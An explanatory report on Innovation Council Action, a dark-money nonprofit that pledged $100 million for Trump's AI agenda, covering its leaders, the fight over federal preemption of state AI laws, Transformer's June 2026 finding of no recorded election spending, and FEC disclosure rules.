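# Innovation Council Action and its $100 million pledge for Trump's AI agenda

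## What is Innovation Council Action, and what did it promise?

Innovation Council Action is an American political nonprofit. In March 2026, it announced a plan to spend $100 million promoting President Donald Trump's policies on artificial intelligence. In June, the AI politics publication Transformer reported in *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* finding no trace of election spending by the group in federal or state records.

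Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, publicly leads the group, which press reports often call Innovation Council. Its best-known supporter is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's "AI czar" until three days before the launch. Its agenda includes light regulation, faster construction of data centers, competition with China, and a single federal rulebook in place of state AI laws, known as preemption. Other industry groups want much the same, but Axios (2026), which broke the story of the launch, set this one apart because it exists to boost Trump's own priorities. Leading the Future, the largest of the older groups, also supports Democrats, which had irritated the White House.

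### Midterms, PACs and nonprofits

The midterms are the congressional elections held halfway through a president's four-year term. All 435 seats in the House of Representatives and about a third of those in the Senate are at stake, so a president's party can lose either chamber even though the president is not on the ballot. The 2026 midterms fell on November 3. Voters choose each party's candidates in primaries during the months before. In a district that leans heavily towards one party, the primary often decides who goes to Congress, so groups with money to spend tend to spend it early.

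A political action committee (PAC) collects contributions and spends them on elections. It registers with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and reports its donors and spending. It may give directly to candidates, but the law limits how much it can accept and give. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts, but it must still disclose its donors. It may not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them.

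Innovation Council Action is a 501(c)(4), an advocacy nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. A 501(c)(4) can lobby, advertise for a policy and do some election work, as long as election spending is not most of what it does, according to Transformer. It does not have to name its donors publicly. From the start, reporters called the group "dark money", the usual term for political spending whose original donors the public cannot see.

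Political operatives often pair a nonprofit for policy work with a super PAC for elections. The super PAC Leading the Future has an offshoot, Build American AI, that planned to run issue ads for the industry's legislative program, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). On the opposing side, Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safety and transparency, has ties to three super PACs, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Anyone familiar with this pattern would have expected Innovation Council Action to add a super PAC too.

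### Taylor Budowich

Budowich had already run such a pair. He came up through the Tea Party Express, a conservative activist organization, and worked on Trump's 2020 campaign as a senior adviser and as chief of staff to Donald Trump Jr. *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*, an article in Popular Information, a newsletter openly hostile to him, reports that he then directed more than $200,000 into radio and social media ads to build the crowd in Washington on January 6, 2021, the day of the attack on the Capitol. According to the article, the money came from Julie Jenkins Fancelli, an heir to the Publix supermarket fortune, and passed through a dark-money nonprofit. Budowich sued the congressional committee investigating the attack to keep his bank records from it, and lost.

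After Trump left office in 2021, Budowich became his spokesman, then ran the super PAC MAGA Inc., and then rejoined Trump's 2024 campaign, according to *Trump staffer leaving White House in highest-profile exit yet of second term* (Holmes, 2025). He had founded MAGA Inc. in 2022, and he also founded its associated dark-money nonprofit, Securing American Greatness. The two groups raised and spent more than $600 million during the 2024 campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *Top White House aide Budowich to leave Trump administration*. Money for a presidential candidate is easier to raise than money for a policy, but $100 million was still not an outlandish sum for Budowich to name.

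In January 2025 he joined the White House as deputy chief of staff for communications and personnel. He left for the private sector at the end of September, according to an Axios report that the Washington Examiner cited. The new group was raising money before the year ended.

### David Sacks

Outlets gave Sacks several titles at the time of the launch because his job had just changed. He co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017. In December 2024, Trump appointed him AI and crypto czar, an informal title for the official who leads White House policy in an area. Sacks held the post as a special government employee, a status that allows no more than 130 days of work in any 12 months. On March 26, 2026, he said in a television interview that he had used up that time and was stepping down, Nandita Bose reported for Reuters. Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI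 and Crypto Czar* that an administration official confirmed he was no longer czar. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, alongside Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The council is a federal advisory committee of people from industry and universities.

When Innovation Council Action launched on March 29, Sacks was the co-chair of an advisory committee and a former czar. Popular Information correctly reported that he had recently stepped down. Axios reasonably called him a Trump AI adviser, since he still advised the president and had told an interviewer he would keep helping to advance Trump's AI policy framework. A Fox News story, *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* (Macias, 2026), called him a "White House AI advisor", which suggested a staff job he no longer had. Loose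 labels were still in use in September, when a CBS News headline, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, called him the "top Trump adviser on AI".

He remains on the science council, and Hashim (2026) describes him as its chair in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, a November article in Transformer. Duster (2026) reports in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* that Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now has the czar's title and that Trump named him in October to lead a new White House "Super Intelligence Force", which will coordinate the government's engagement with AI.

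Sacks's exact position matters because of how he worded his endorsement. He predicted that Innovation Council would play a "critical role" in furthering Trump's innovation agenda and added, "We welcome its support at this important juncture." The "we" most naturally refers to the administration. Three days earlier, he could have spoken for its AI policy as the official in charge of it. By March 29 he was an influential outside adviser, and a donor would have been wrong to take his statement as an official endorsement.

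His connection to the group also went beyond an endorsement. A Utah filing that Hashim reported in November lists three directors. Two of them, Mark Woolway and Brian Murray, are the president and chief operating officer of Craft Ventures. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a political fundraiser close to Vice President JD Vance. The filing does not name Budowich. A Craft spokesperson said that the firm is not a donor and has no involvement in the group, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

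### The launch

Axios first reported on the group on Sunday, March 29, and Fox News covered it the same day. Birnbaum (2026), *Group plans $100 million Midterm effort to back Trump AI agenda*, appeared in Bloomberg on Monday. The group had incorporated in Utah in 2025 and, since late that year, had quietly, as Macias put it, been raising money and opened an office in Washington. Budowich told Fox that "the cavalry is coming" for policymakers who stood with the president, and that the group would hold the others accountable. He told Bloomberg that he did not plan to reveal the names of contributors.

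The group planned to score lawmakers on how much they had supported Trump's AI agenda, and to use the scores to decide whom to help and whom to attack. It is unclear how far along the scorecard was. Macias, relying on Axios, wrote that the group had developed one. A day later, Birnbaum wrote that it was still compiling scorecards, and in mid-April Axios reported that the group planned to use one. Neither Macias nor Birnbaum gave the criteria or any lawmaker's rating. This kind of scorecard also can't cover newcomers running for open seats, because they have no record in Congress to grade.

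Reports at the time led people to expect that the nonprofit would set up a super PAC for its election work, as Transformer and later Hashim recalled. But a federal committee called Innovation Council PAC, with the same website as the nonprofit, had existed since October 2025. A spokesperson for Innovation Council Action later said that the reported plans had never had anything to do with it.

### How much, and on what?

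All the coverage gives the figure as $100 million, but reports differ on what the money was for and whether the group already had it.

Axios and Macias both reported a plan to spend more than $100 million and tied it to the midterms. Birnbaum described it more broadly, as a $100 million campaign to promote the administration's AI agenda during the midterms. In the same article, she described Leading the Future's similarly sized pledge as money for "bolstering candidates friendly to the sector", which can be quite different from promoting an agenda in an election year.

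Press accounts made it even less clear what the $100 million figure meant. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* called it an ad campaign in its headline and described Budowich as the president's AI adviser. Popular Information wrote in one place that the group was "reportedly planning" to spend the money and in another that Budowich had "been handed a boatload of AI cash", though the same article acknowledged that nothing was known about the donors. Transformer's June article said the group had promised to spend $100 million on promoting Trump's agenda, but also that it had arrived with "a claimed $100m war chest". Its November article, by Hashim, described the pledge as $100 million for the midterms.

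These versions mix up three separate claims. A plan to spend is a statement of intent. Budowich could have made one with very little in the bank, based on money donors had promised or he hoped they would give, and he could have cut it back later without telling anybody. A war chest is money already raised. Neither Macias nor Birnbaum reported how much the group had collected by March, and a 501(c)(4) does not have to publish that figure until it files its annual tax return. Election spending is narrower than either, covering only ads that urge people to vote for or against a candidate and gifts to committees that buy such ads. In federal races, it appears in FEC records. An ad praising Trump's AI framework, a lobbyist's salary and the rent on a Washington office would all count towards a $100 million campaign to promote an agenda, but not towards election spending.

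The three numbers can differ widely even when an organization plainly has the money. Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios, while the super PAC itself held about $51 million in cash. Two months later, Transformer put Leading the Future's spending on the midterms at a little over $22 million.

If Innovation Council Action, as a 501(c)(4), must keep election spending below half of its work, and that work is measured in dollars, then a $100 million budget would let it spend less than $50 million on elections. To spend $100 million on elections itself, it would need a budget of more than $200 million. Donors could avoid that limit by giving directly to a super PAC, but the super PAC would have to name them, and Budowich had said he did not plan to name anyone. If they instead gave anonymously to the nonprofit and it passed the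 money to a super PAC, that transfer would count as the nonprofit's election spending, and the limit would apply again. The Axios and Fox version, with more than $100 million for the midterms, is therefore hard to reconcile with a $100 million nonprofit and anonymous donors unless "the midterms" includes a lot of policy advertising that runs in an election year.

The group did not clarify this. Fox and Bloomberg gave the $100 million figure in their own words, and the remarks they quoted from Budowich and Sacks contain no dollar amount. When Transformer asked about the group in June, the group's spokesperson said the reporting on its spending and structure "remains accurate" but did not say which reporting.

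## Why did Trump's allies want an AI group of their own?

Innovation Council Action launched nine days after the White House sent Congress its proposals for a national AI law, and Budowich presented the group as support for those proposals. He told Fox that Trump "built the framework" and that the group existed so that the president would not have to fight alone. Leading the Future was already pressing for a single national framework, but it was willing to help elect Democrats.

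### The policy

The framework grew out of an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Trump signed on December 11, 2025. The order directed federal agencies to act against state AI laws. The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge those laws in court, and the commerce secretary had 90 days to identify the most onerous ones. States with laws on that list would lose their remaining federal broadband money for anything other than building networks, as far as federal law allows. Trump also told agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. The order names one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", on the grounds that it may force AI models to give false results.

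A president can't repeal a state law. As the law firm Pillsbury pointed out, state AI laws stay in force until the state changes them, federal law preempts them or a court strikes them down. Trump therefore also told Sacks and Kratsios, then his AI czar and science adviser, to recommend legislation. The result was the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, dated March 20, 2026.

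The White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Under the proposal, states could no longer regulate how companies develop AI, or penalize a developer when somebody else uses its model to break the law. Congress would not create a new federal AI regulator and would leave the work to existing agencies and industry standards. To speed up data centers, the White House wanted faster federal permits so that developers could generate their own power on site. It also wanted a guarantee that households would not pay more for electricity as a result. States would keep their zoning laws, which are one of the main ways to stop a data center.

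Competition with China was the main reason Trump gave for hurrying. Without one federal standard, he wrote in a post quoted by ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*, "China will easily catch us in the AI race". ASIS, an association of security professionals, also cited a count of 38 states that had adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025. A company that sells one model nationwide has to track them all, which is hardest for a start-up with few lawyers. This is a reasonable argument for uniform rules but not for lenient ones, since a strict federal law would end the patchwork just as well. The White House wanted the standard to be "minimally burdensome" as well as uniform, and that extra condition has caused much of the trouble in Congress.

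### What preemption would change for a state

A California law, AB 2013, requires AI developers of any size to publish a summary of the data they train on. California can keep enforcing it under Trump's order, though the state may have to defend it in court and may lose some broadband money. An act of Congress that preempted the law would end California's power to enforce it.

AB 2013 and part of SB 942 were among the laws that a June 2026 draft bill would have overridden, according to a guide from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the draft. That part of SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video that their systems generate. A federal standards agency would have written voluntary standards to replace the watermarking rule.

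Under the White House framework, the state could still enforce general laws against fraud, including scams run through a chatbot. It could also protect consumers and children, and set rules for its own agencies' use of AI. Courts would probably have to settle the harder cases. For example, a consumer-protection suit over a developer's training choice could be seen as both enforcing a general law and regulating AI development.

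### Preemption in Congress

The first attempt to stop states from regulating AI was a 10-year ban in the version of Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill that the House passed in 2025. According to LawAI, a research group on law and AI, the ban would have swept away all state laws aimed specifically at AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing". The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026).

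Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress always passes, and gave up in December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the proposed block "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. McGuireWoods Consulting explains in *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) that the administration turned to an executive order because Congress had declined to act.

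In 2026 the sponsors of preemption began to offer federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a draft two days before the White House framework. The two shared most priorities, but Alston & Bird, a law firm, noted that she differed on copyright and developers' liability and wanted to repeal Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what users post. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 ban, released the draft that would have overridden AB 2013. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have faced new federal requirements, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares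 with state laws. LawAI called the draft a true compromise that "everyone hates" and opposed it as written, but favored a version with narrower preemption.

In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require safety frameworks and independent checks of advanced models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, considered it an improvement but objected to its preemption of state laws and its lack of a whistleblower channel. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do" (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in the same article that there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing".

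By September the best hope for a bill that year was a negotiation among Thune, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Its terms had moved a long way from the White House framework. Drawing on Reuters, Stan (2026) wrote in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers would owe a "duty of care" to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in court. The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The bill would still override state AI laws. But the negotiators had published no text, and Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety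 talks* that they disagreed about how far to go.

Republicans then lost Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027 and plan bills on independent testing of advanced models and on companies' liability for harm, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story. Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that, as of November 20, Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed and one senator had proposed a special committee on AI.

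As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted any form of preemption. A deal remains possible because some safety advocates would accept one. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington came up with a comprehensive federal approach. The light-touch version Trump asked for in March is much less likely to pass.

### Leading the Future and the White House

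Leading the Future started in August 2025, promising more than $100 million and taking a position close to Sacks's, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. Its early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investor Ron Conway. Conway had supported Kamala Harris in 2024, but Lonsdale was a vocal Trump supporter and Andreessen Horowitz's co-founder Marc Andreessen was a close adviser to the president.

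The group was designed to be bipartisan. One of its leaders, Zac Moffatt, runs a Republican consulting firm and had worked for Mitt Romney. The other, Josh Vlasto, had worked for two prominent New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. Vlasto was also a strategist for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the founders used as a model for the new group. Fairshake had backed friendly candidates of both parties in 2024, and Congress later passed a major bill on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency.

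Leading the Future had good reasons to support some Democrats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Republicans held 53 seats, so a preemption law would need Democratic votes. In a safely Democratic district, the industry can only influence which Democrat wins. Popular Information noted that the two Democrats Leading the Future had supported by mid-March 2026, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, were running in Illinois districts that a Republican was unlikely to win. Helping them did little to endanger the Republican majority.

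In October 2025, NBC News reported in *'Slap in the face'* that White House officials were nonetheless frustrated that AI money might help Democrats retake Congress, and by Vlasto's role. Democrats needed to gain only three seats to win the House. An official said Leading the Future had not consulted the White House before launching, and that a group run by "Schumer acolytes" would "not have the blessing of the president or his team". The official warned the group's donors against "getting on the wrong side of Trump world" and said the White House was keeping track of who took part. A second person, familiar with the White House's thinking, used the phrase "slap in the face".

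NBC's sources were anonymous, so it is hard to tell whether Trump had approved the threat or an aide was acting on their own. The difference may not have mattered much to a donor with business before the government.

### Money that looked like repair

Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who fund Leading the Future, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the president's super PAC, in September 2025, according to Popular Information. The gift could be seen as an attempt to make peace with Trump, whose staff Leading the Future had annoyed. The Brockmans also gave Leading the Future $12.5 million each, which adds up to the same amount.

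The Brockmans gave to MAGA Inc. a month before NBC's story, so the timing doesn't establish that the gift was an apology. They might already have heard complaints privately, since Leading the Future had launched in August. They might equally have wanted good relations with the president for reasons unrelated to Leading the Future.

The other commitment was Leading the Future's pledge of $5 million to support Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman and Trump ally, for governor of Florida. Soon after Innovation Council Action's launch, Popular Information wrote that the pledge was "reportedly" an effort to solidify Leading the Future's relationship with the White House, but it did not say when the pledge was made. This account of the motive is secondhand, though there is even less evidence of the motive for the Brockmans' gift. Leading the Future also had a policy reason to back Donalds, because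 governors sign and veto state AI laws and Ron DeSantis, whom Donalds hoped to succeed, was a Republican who opposed preemption.

The White House still objected after both payments because Leading the Future kept supporting Democrats. A new group that would support only the president's side resolved that complaint. Popular Information wrote that the AI industry intended the group, and Budowich's role in it, to placate Trump's allies, and Transformer described it as the perceived solution to the problem. Neither publication quotes anyone involved saying so. The inference is still strong, because officials warned donors off Leading the Future in October, and by the end of the year Budowich, who had just left the White House, was raising money for an alternative.

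### The cases for and against a loyal group

Budowich argued that Trump was leading the AI race against China and that his supporters in Congress deserved help. The second person in NBC's story was more bluntly partisan, saying that AI had "no better ally" than Trump, so it made no sense for companies to help elect his opponents. This argument has some merit, because the majority party decides which bills get a vote, and even a Democrat who likes the industry helps put Democratic leaders in charge. The incoming majority's plans for testing, liability and hearings with AI executives are roughly what Trump's allies had warned donors about.

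But preemption needs Democrats. The most serious efforts of 2026, the Trahan–Obernolte bill and the Senate talks, both had a Democratic partner. A group that rewards loyalty to Trump could keep wavering Republicans on his side, but it had little to offer Klobuchar or Trahan. Leading the Future's strategy was therefore better for passing a law.

Critics, including Popular Information, were more concerned about the undisclosed donors. White House officials had said they were watching who gave to Leading the Future, and a company trying to regain favor could now give to Budowich's group instead. It could tell the White House about its gift without voters finding out. *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group hostile to industry influence, adds that the industry had already shaped much of the policy. It cites a Bloomberg report that Andreessen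 Horowitz influenced the December order. It also says that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg reportedly persuaded Trump in May 2026 to drop an order regulating the most advanced models, after which he issued a weaker one.

This shows only that donors had an opportunity to buy favor. The Next Web wrote in July that the group's "reported donors" included the Winklevoss twins, who are cryptocurrency investors, and people around Musk's company xAI. But it gave no source and listed the nonprofit as a super PAC, so the names are weak evidence. The Brockmans' gift shows that a donor who wants the president's attention can get it openly, through MAGA Inc. Undisclosed giving would appeal mostly to donors whose employees, customers or Democratic friends might object.

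### Republicans as targets

Budowich had promised to hold to account the policymakers who did not stand with Trump, and many Republicans fit that description. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia and DeSantis all resisted putting preemption in the defense bill. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In November 2025, *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) treated the anger on the right as a serious threat to the president's plans.

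But the best-known opponents were poor targets for a 2026 campaign. Greene resigned from Congress in January, Hawley does not face voters again until 2030, and Florida's term limit barred DeSantis from seeking another term as governor. A scorecard would also have been an awkward way to find less famous opponents, because the clearest vote on preemption was the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to drop the ban. Nearly every Republican was in the majority, including Cruz, who had championed the ban, so almost all of them would have failed a scorecard that counted that vote.

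## What did Transformer find in June 2026?

On June 17, 2026, in the middle of primary season, Veronica Irwin reported in Transformer that she had found no spending by Innovation Council Action in federal and state records or in searches for ads on Meta and Google. She also found that an officer of the group had filed to dissolve it in late April, reversed the filing within minutes, and closed a super PAC with almost the same name the next day.

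Irwin's conclusion was cautious. She described a "stuttering start" and allowed that the group might simply be waiting for the general election in November.

### No election spending on record

Most importantly, Transformer searched federal election records and found no reports of the group buying campaign ads or giving to PACs. Even a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret must report the campaign ads it buys to the FEC, and any PAC it gives to must disclose the gift.

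This matters more than the article's other findings because the law would have required a record if the group had done what the press said it would do. Nothing required the group to keep a super PAC open or to find an audience for a video.

Budowich earlier ran a nonprofit, Securing American Greatness, alongside the super PAC MAGA Inc. The nonprofit gave the super PAC $62 million, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles political organizations. The public could see the amount and the nonprofit's name, but not who had funded it. If Budowich had moved money the same way in 2026, the transfer would have appeared in some committee's reports.

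However, PACs report gifts weeks or even months after they receive them, so a donation made in May could easily not have appeared by June 17. Hashim removed most of that doubt on November 6, three days after the election, when he wrote that Transformer still had no record of the group giving to another PAC. He was also less cautious than Irwin, writing that the $100 million "never materialized". That fairly describes the election spending, but not necessarily the money the group had raised.

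The search of state records is weaker evidence, because each state publishes its own election reports and Transformer did not list the states it had checked. Innovation Council Action opposed state AI laws, so it had good reason to care about governors and state legislators. A contribution to one of their races could be in a state database that few national reporters check.

The search for ads on Meta and Google covered some of what election records leave out, such as issue ads. Both companies keep public archives of political advertising, where a big campaign under the group's own name should have been easy to find. The archives do not cover television or payments to people who post on a client's behalf. For example, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) reported in November that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money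 to promote mostly pro-industry articles, including some by the group's senior policy adviser.

By the time of Irwin's article, five other AI super PACs had together spent more than $44 million on the midterms. She found it strange that a group with such a heavily publicized budget had missed the fierce primaries in which Leading the Future and Public First were spending. It is a little less strange for a group devoted to Trump, because his endorsement often settles a Republican primary without outside help. Saving the money for the autumn would have been reasonable, but Hashim's November article makes it hard to believe that the group then spent anything close to the promised amount.

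### The closed super PAC

On April 30, Charles Gantt filed to terminate Innovation Council PAC. He was the PAC's treasurer and also an officer and director of the nonprofit Innovation Council Action. The two groups shared a website, InnovationCouncil.com.

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) classes the committee as a super PAC and lists $0 raised, $0 spent and $0 on hand as of April 30, the day of Gantt's filing. The committee's closure therefore removed one possible route for the $100 million but did not remove any of the money.

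According to the FEC's *Terminating a committee*, a committee may close only if it no longer takes in or spends money and does not intend to. Gantt's filing therefore meant that nobody planned to use this particular committee in the midterms, but anyone could still have set up another. MAGA Inc.'s *Statement of Organization* (2025), the form on which a committee registers, is four pages long and requires little more than a name, an address, the type of committee, a treasurer and a bank.

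A group might close an empty committee simply to avoid filing reports, which are required even when there is nothing to report. Donors who wanted to stay anonymous would have given to the nonprofit instead, so the committee's $0 doesn't show how much the nonprofit had.

Still, the timing is awkward for the group, which shut its existing super PAC only a month after the press had expected it to create one. That super PAC had a suitable name and the right website, and primary season was well under way, so organizers who expected to need one by the summer would have had little reason to close it. Most likely, by the end of April they had no immediate plans to run their own super PAC. They could still have meant to give to somebody else's, so the absence of any such gift is more telling than the closure.

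### The 11-minute dissolution

The day before he closed the committee, Gantt had filed to dissolve the nonprofit itself. Eleven minutes later he filed to revoke the dissolution.

If the first filing had stood, it would have ended the campaign. Under the Utah Code's *Effect of dissolution* provision, a dissolved nonprofit continues to exist but may only wind up its affairs, such as by collecting its assets and passing them on. The group could not have kept advertising, lobbying or scoring members of Congress.

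The directors might have decided to give up, or to move the work to another organization, and then changed their minds, but 11 minutes is very little time for a board to do that. The Utah Code's *Dissolution by incorporators or directors if no members* provision lets a majority of directors authorize the dissolution of a nonprofit that has no members. Its *Revocation of dissolution* provision generally requires a nonprofit to authorize a reversal in the same way and allows 120 days to do so, which would have given a board with second thoughts time to meet and vote.

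A mistake fits the timing better. Gantt closed Innovation Council PAC the next day, so he may have been told to shut down one organization called Innovation Council and started with the wrong one. But the two filings go to different offices, one to the state of Utah and the other to the FEC, and someone who files for a living should not easily confuse them. A vague instruction could explain the mix-up, as could a plan to close several related entities if somebody put the nonprofit on the list by accident. This is guesswork, and neither Gantt nor the group has publicly explained what happened.

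Whatever the cause, the nonprofit survived. Hashim's November article describes a recent Utah filing with a new list of directors, which a group about to dissolve would have had little reason to prepare. The reversed dissolution is the strangest thing Transformer found, but it is almost no help in judging whether the group had $100 million or meant to spend it.

### Charles Gantt

Gantt's name on both sets of papers links the group to Budowich's earlier work, because Gantt was the treasurer of the super PAC MAGA Inc. Its July 2025 registration form lists him as treasurer and keeper of its records, and he signed a report that MAGA Inc. (2026) filed in February, two months before the events in Utah.

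Gantt's role may not mean much, because compliance firms keep the books and file the reports for political committees, and one person often signs for many of them. MAGA Inc.'s address is "c/o Bulldog Compliance" in Beverly, Massachusetts, and Gantt uses the same address. ProPublica also lists him as treasurer of Make Montana Great, a super PAC that raised $205,000 in the 2024 election cycle, and of Fight To Win America, Inc, which raised $60,000. A treasurer like this makes sure the forms are correct and on time, and does not usually decide whether a client will spend $100 million.

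He had more formal power at Innovation Council Action, where Transformer found that he was a director as well as an officer. New nonprofits sometimes fill their first board with whoever is handling the paperwork, and that may have happened here. He is not among the three directors in the later Utah filing, so he had apparently left the board by the autumn. Those directors' ties to Sacks and Vance better indicate who was behind the group.

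### The video with 15 views

In late April the group posted a YouTube video that praised the achievements of American AI companies and included a clip of Trump. At most 15 people had watched the video when Transformer published its article about seven weeks later. The group was more active on X, where it had recently shared footage from *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and several positive news stories about AI.

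The view count for the "flop" video, which Irwin put near the top of her article, measures only the audience for one video on one site. It doesn't help estimate a budget, because a group can spend a lot on a video that nobody watches, or show the same footage somewhere else.

The group had evidently paid little or nothing to promote the video, which had only 15 views. Even a few hundred dollars of advertising on YouTube, which Google owns, would normally bring in far more. The search of Google's ads also suggested that the group hadn't paid for promotion. This was a missed opportunity for an organization that was supposed to be preparing one of the year's largest AI campaigns, though it would be inexpensive to fix.

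### The group's reply

Transformer asked the group about the apparent end of Innovation Council PAC. A spokesperson replied that the reporting on the group's spending and structure "remains accurate" and "was never tied to the PAC in question". The spokesperson attributed the idea of a connection to the "wishful thinking" of people who had repeatedly failed to sell a "lame story" to more reputable publications.

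The part about the PAC is plausible. Innovation Council PAC was five months old when the group announced its plans, and it never raised any money, so the $100 million may well have been unrelated to the PAC. But the spokesperson did not tell Transformer what it had been for, despite the PAC's obvious links to the group.

The first part of the reply is harder to accept. Macias had described a midterm plan to support candidates who favored deregulation and oppose those who wanted stricter rules. If the spokesperson meant that plan, the group had four and a half months left to spend nearly all of the money, and Transformer found no sign afterwards that it had. If the spokesperson meant a broader campaign, nobody outside the group could have checked the statement.

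The quoted reply also contains no example of spending. Naming one ad, one donation or one candidate the group had helped would have undercut the article without exposing any donors. The omission makes it more likely that there was nothing to name, although such groups often refuse to discuss their finances on principle. The lack of comment on the dissolution is less significant, because Transformer presents the reply as an answer to a question about the PAC.

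The spokesperson suggested that someone had planted the story, but Transformer wrote that it had received no tip and had looked at the FEC's website out of curiosity. The spokesperson's remark implies that other people had noticed the same filings and offered them to other newsrooms, which may be true. A tip wouldn't affect whether the findings are right, since it would have led a reporter to the same records in the FEC's free database.

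## What would public records show if the group had spent money, and what could they miss?

A nonprofit that buys ads for or against a candidate for Congress must report the spending to the FEC within days. If it spends money promoting a policy instead, the first official record may be a tax return filed a year or more later. The lack of records that Transformer reported in June is therefore strong evidence against spending on candidate ads, but almost no evidence about spending to promote a policy.

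### Ads that urge a vote

The strictest rules apply to independent expenditures, which are ads that expressly urge people to vote for or against a candidate and are not coordinated with a campaign. Nonprofits report them on Form 5. According to the FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5*, a nonprofit must file a quarterly report once it has spent more than $250 on an election in a calendar year. The report for July to September is due on October 15, according to the FEC's instructions for the form (2013).

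Larger purchases have much shorter deadlines. Once a nonprofit has spent $10,000 on a race, it has 48 hours from the ad's first appearance to file a report, and it must file again each time it spends another $10,000. In roughly the last 20 days before the election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Each report gives the amount, the date, the company that received the money and the candidate the ad supported or opposed. Even a single television ad in one congressional district would normally leave a record. A group that spent tens of millions of dollars on such ads would have had to file many reports or break the law many times.

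These fast reports don't have to name donors. The quarterly report does, but FEC commissioners have disagreed about which donors it must include. Until a federal court threw out the rule in 2018, a nonprofit had to name only people who had given money for a particular ad, which a careful donor could easily avoid doing. Under guidance the FEC (2018) issued afterwards, a nonprofit that buys candidate ads must name anyone who gave it more than $200 that year to influence federal elections, even if the money was meant for a super PAC.

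*FEC Emergency Rule Affirms Greater Donor Disclosure Requirements for Nonprofits* (2022), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes a disagreement among commissioners over which donors a nonprofit must name. Three Republicans thought it had to name only those who had earmarked their gifts for campaign ads or had answered an appeal to fund them. Two Democrats wrote in one case that a group should have disclosed "nearly all" the donations it received in the period when it bought ads. A donor who gave during that period without instructions, and not in response to such an appeal, would stay anonymous under the Republican reading but would usually be named under the Democratic one.

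Wiley Rein expected many nonprofits to avoid the problem by spending on other kinds of advertising. Budowich had the same reason to do so, because he wanted to keep his contributors' names private.

### Ads that name a candidate but don't ask for votes

A television ad can praise or attack a politician's position on AI without telling anyone how to vote. Under election law, such an ad is an "electioneering communication" if it names a federal candidate, reaches that candidate's voters and airs shortly before an election. The rules cover radio and television during the 60 days before a general election (Renaud and Woodson, 2024, *Federal Electioneering Communication Rules Apply Starting September 6*). In 2026, that period began on September 4.

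An organization that spends more than $10,000 a year on these ads must report them within 24 hours, according to the FEC's *Electioneering communications*. The report, on Form 9, names the candidates in the ad, the companies that received the money and anyone who gave money to further the ad.

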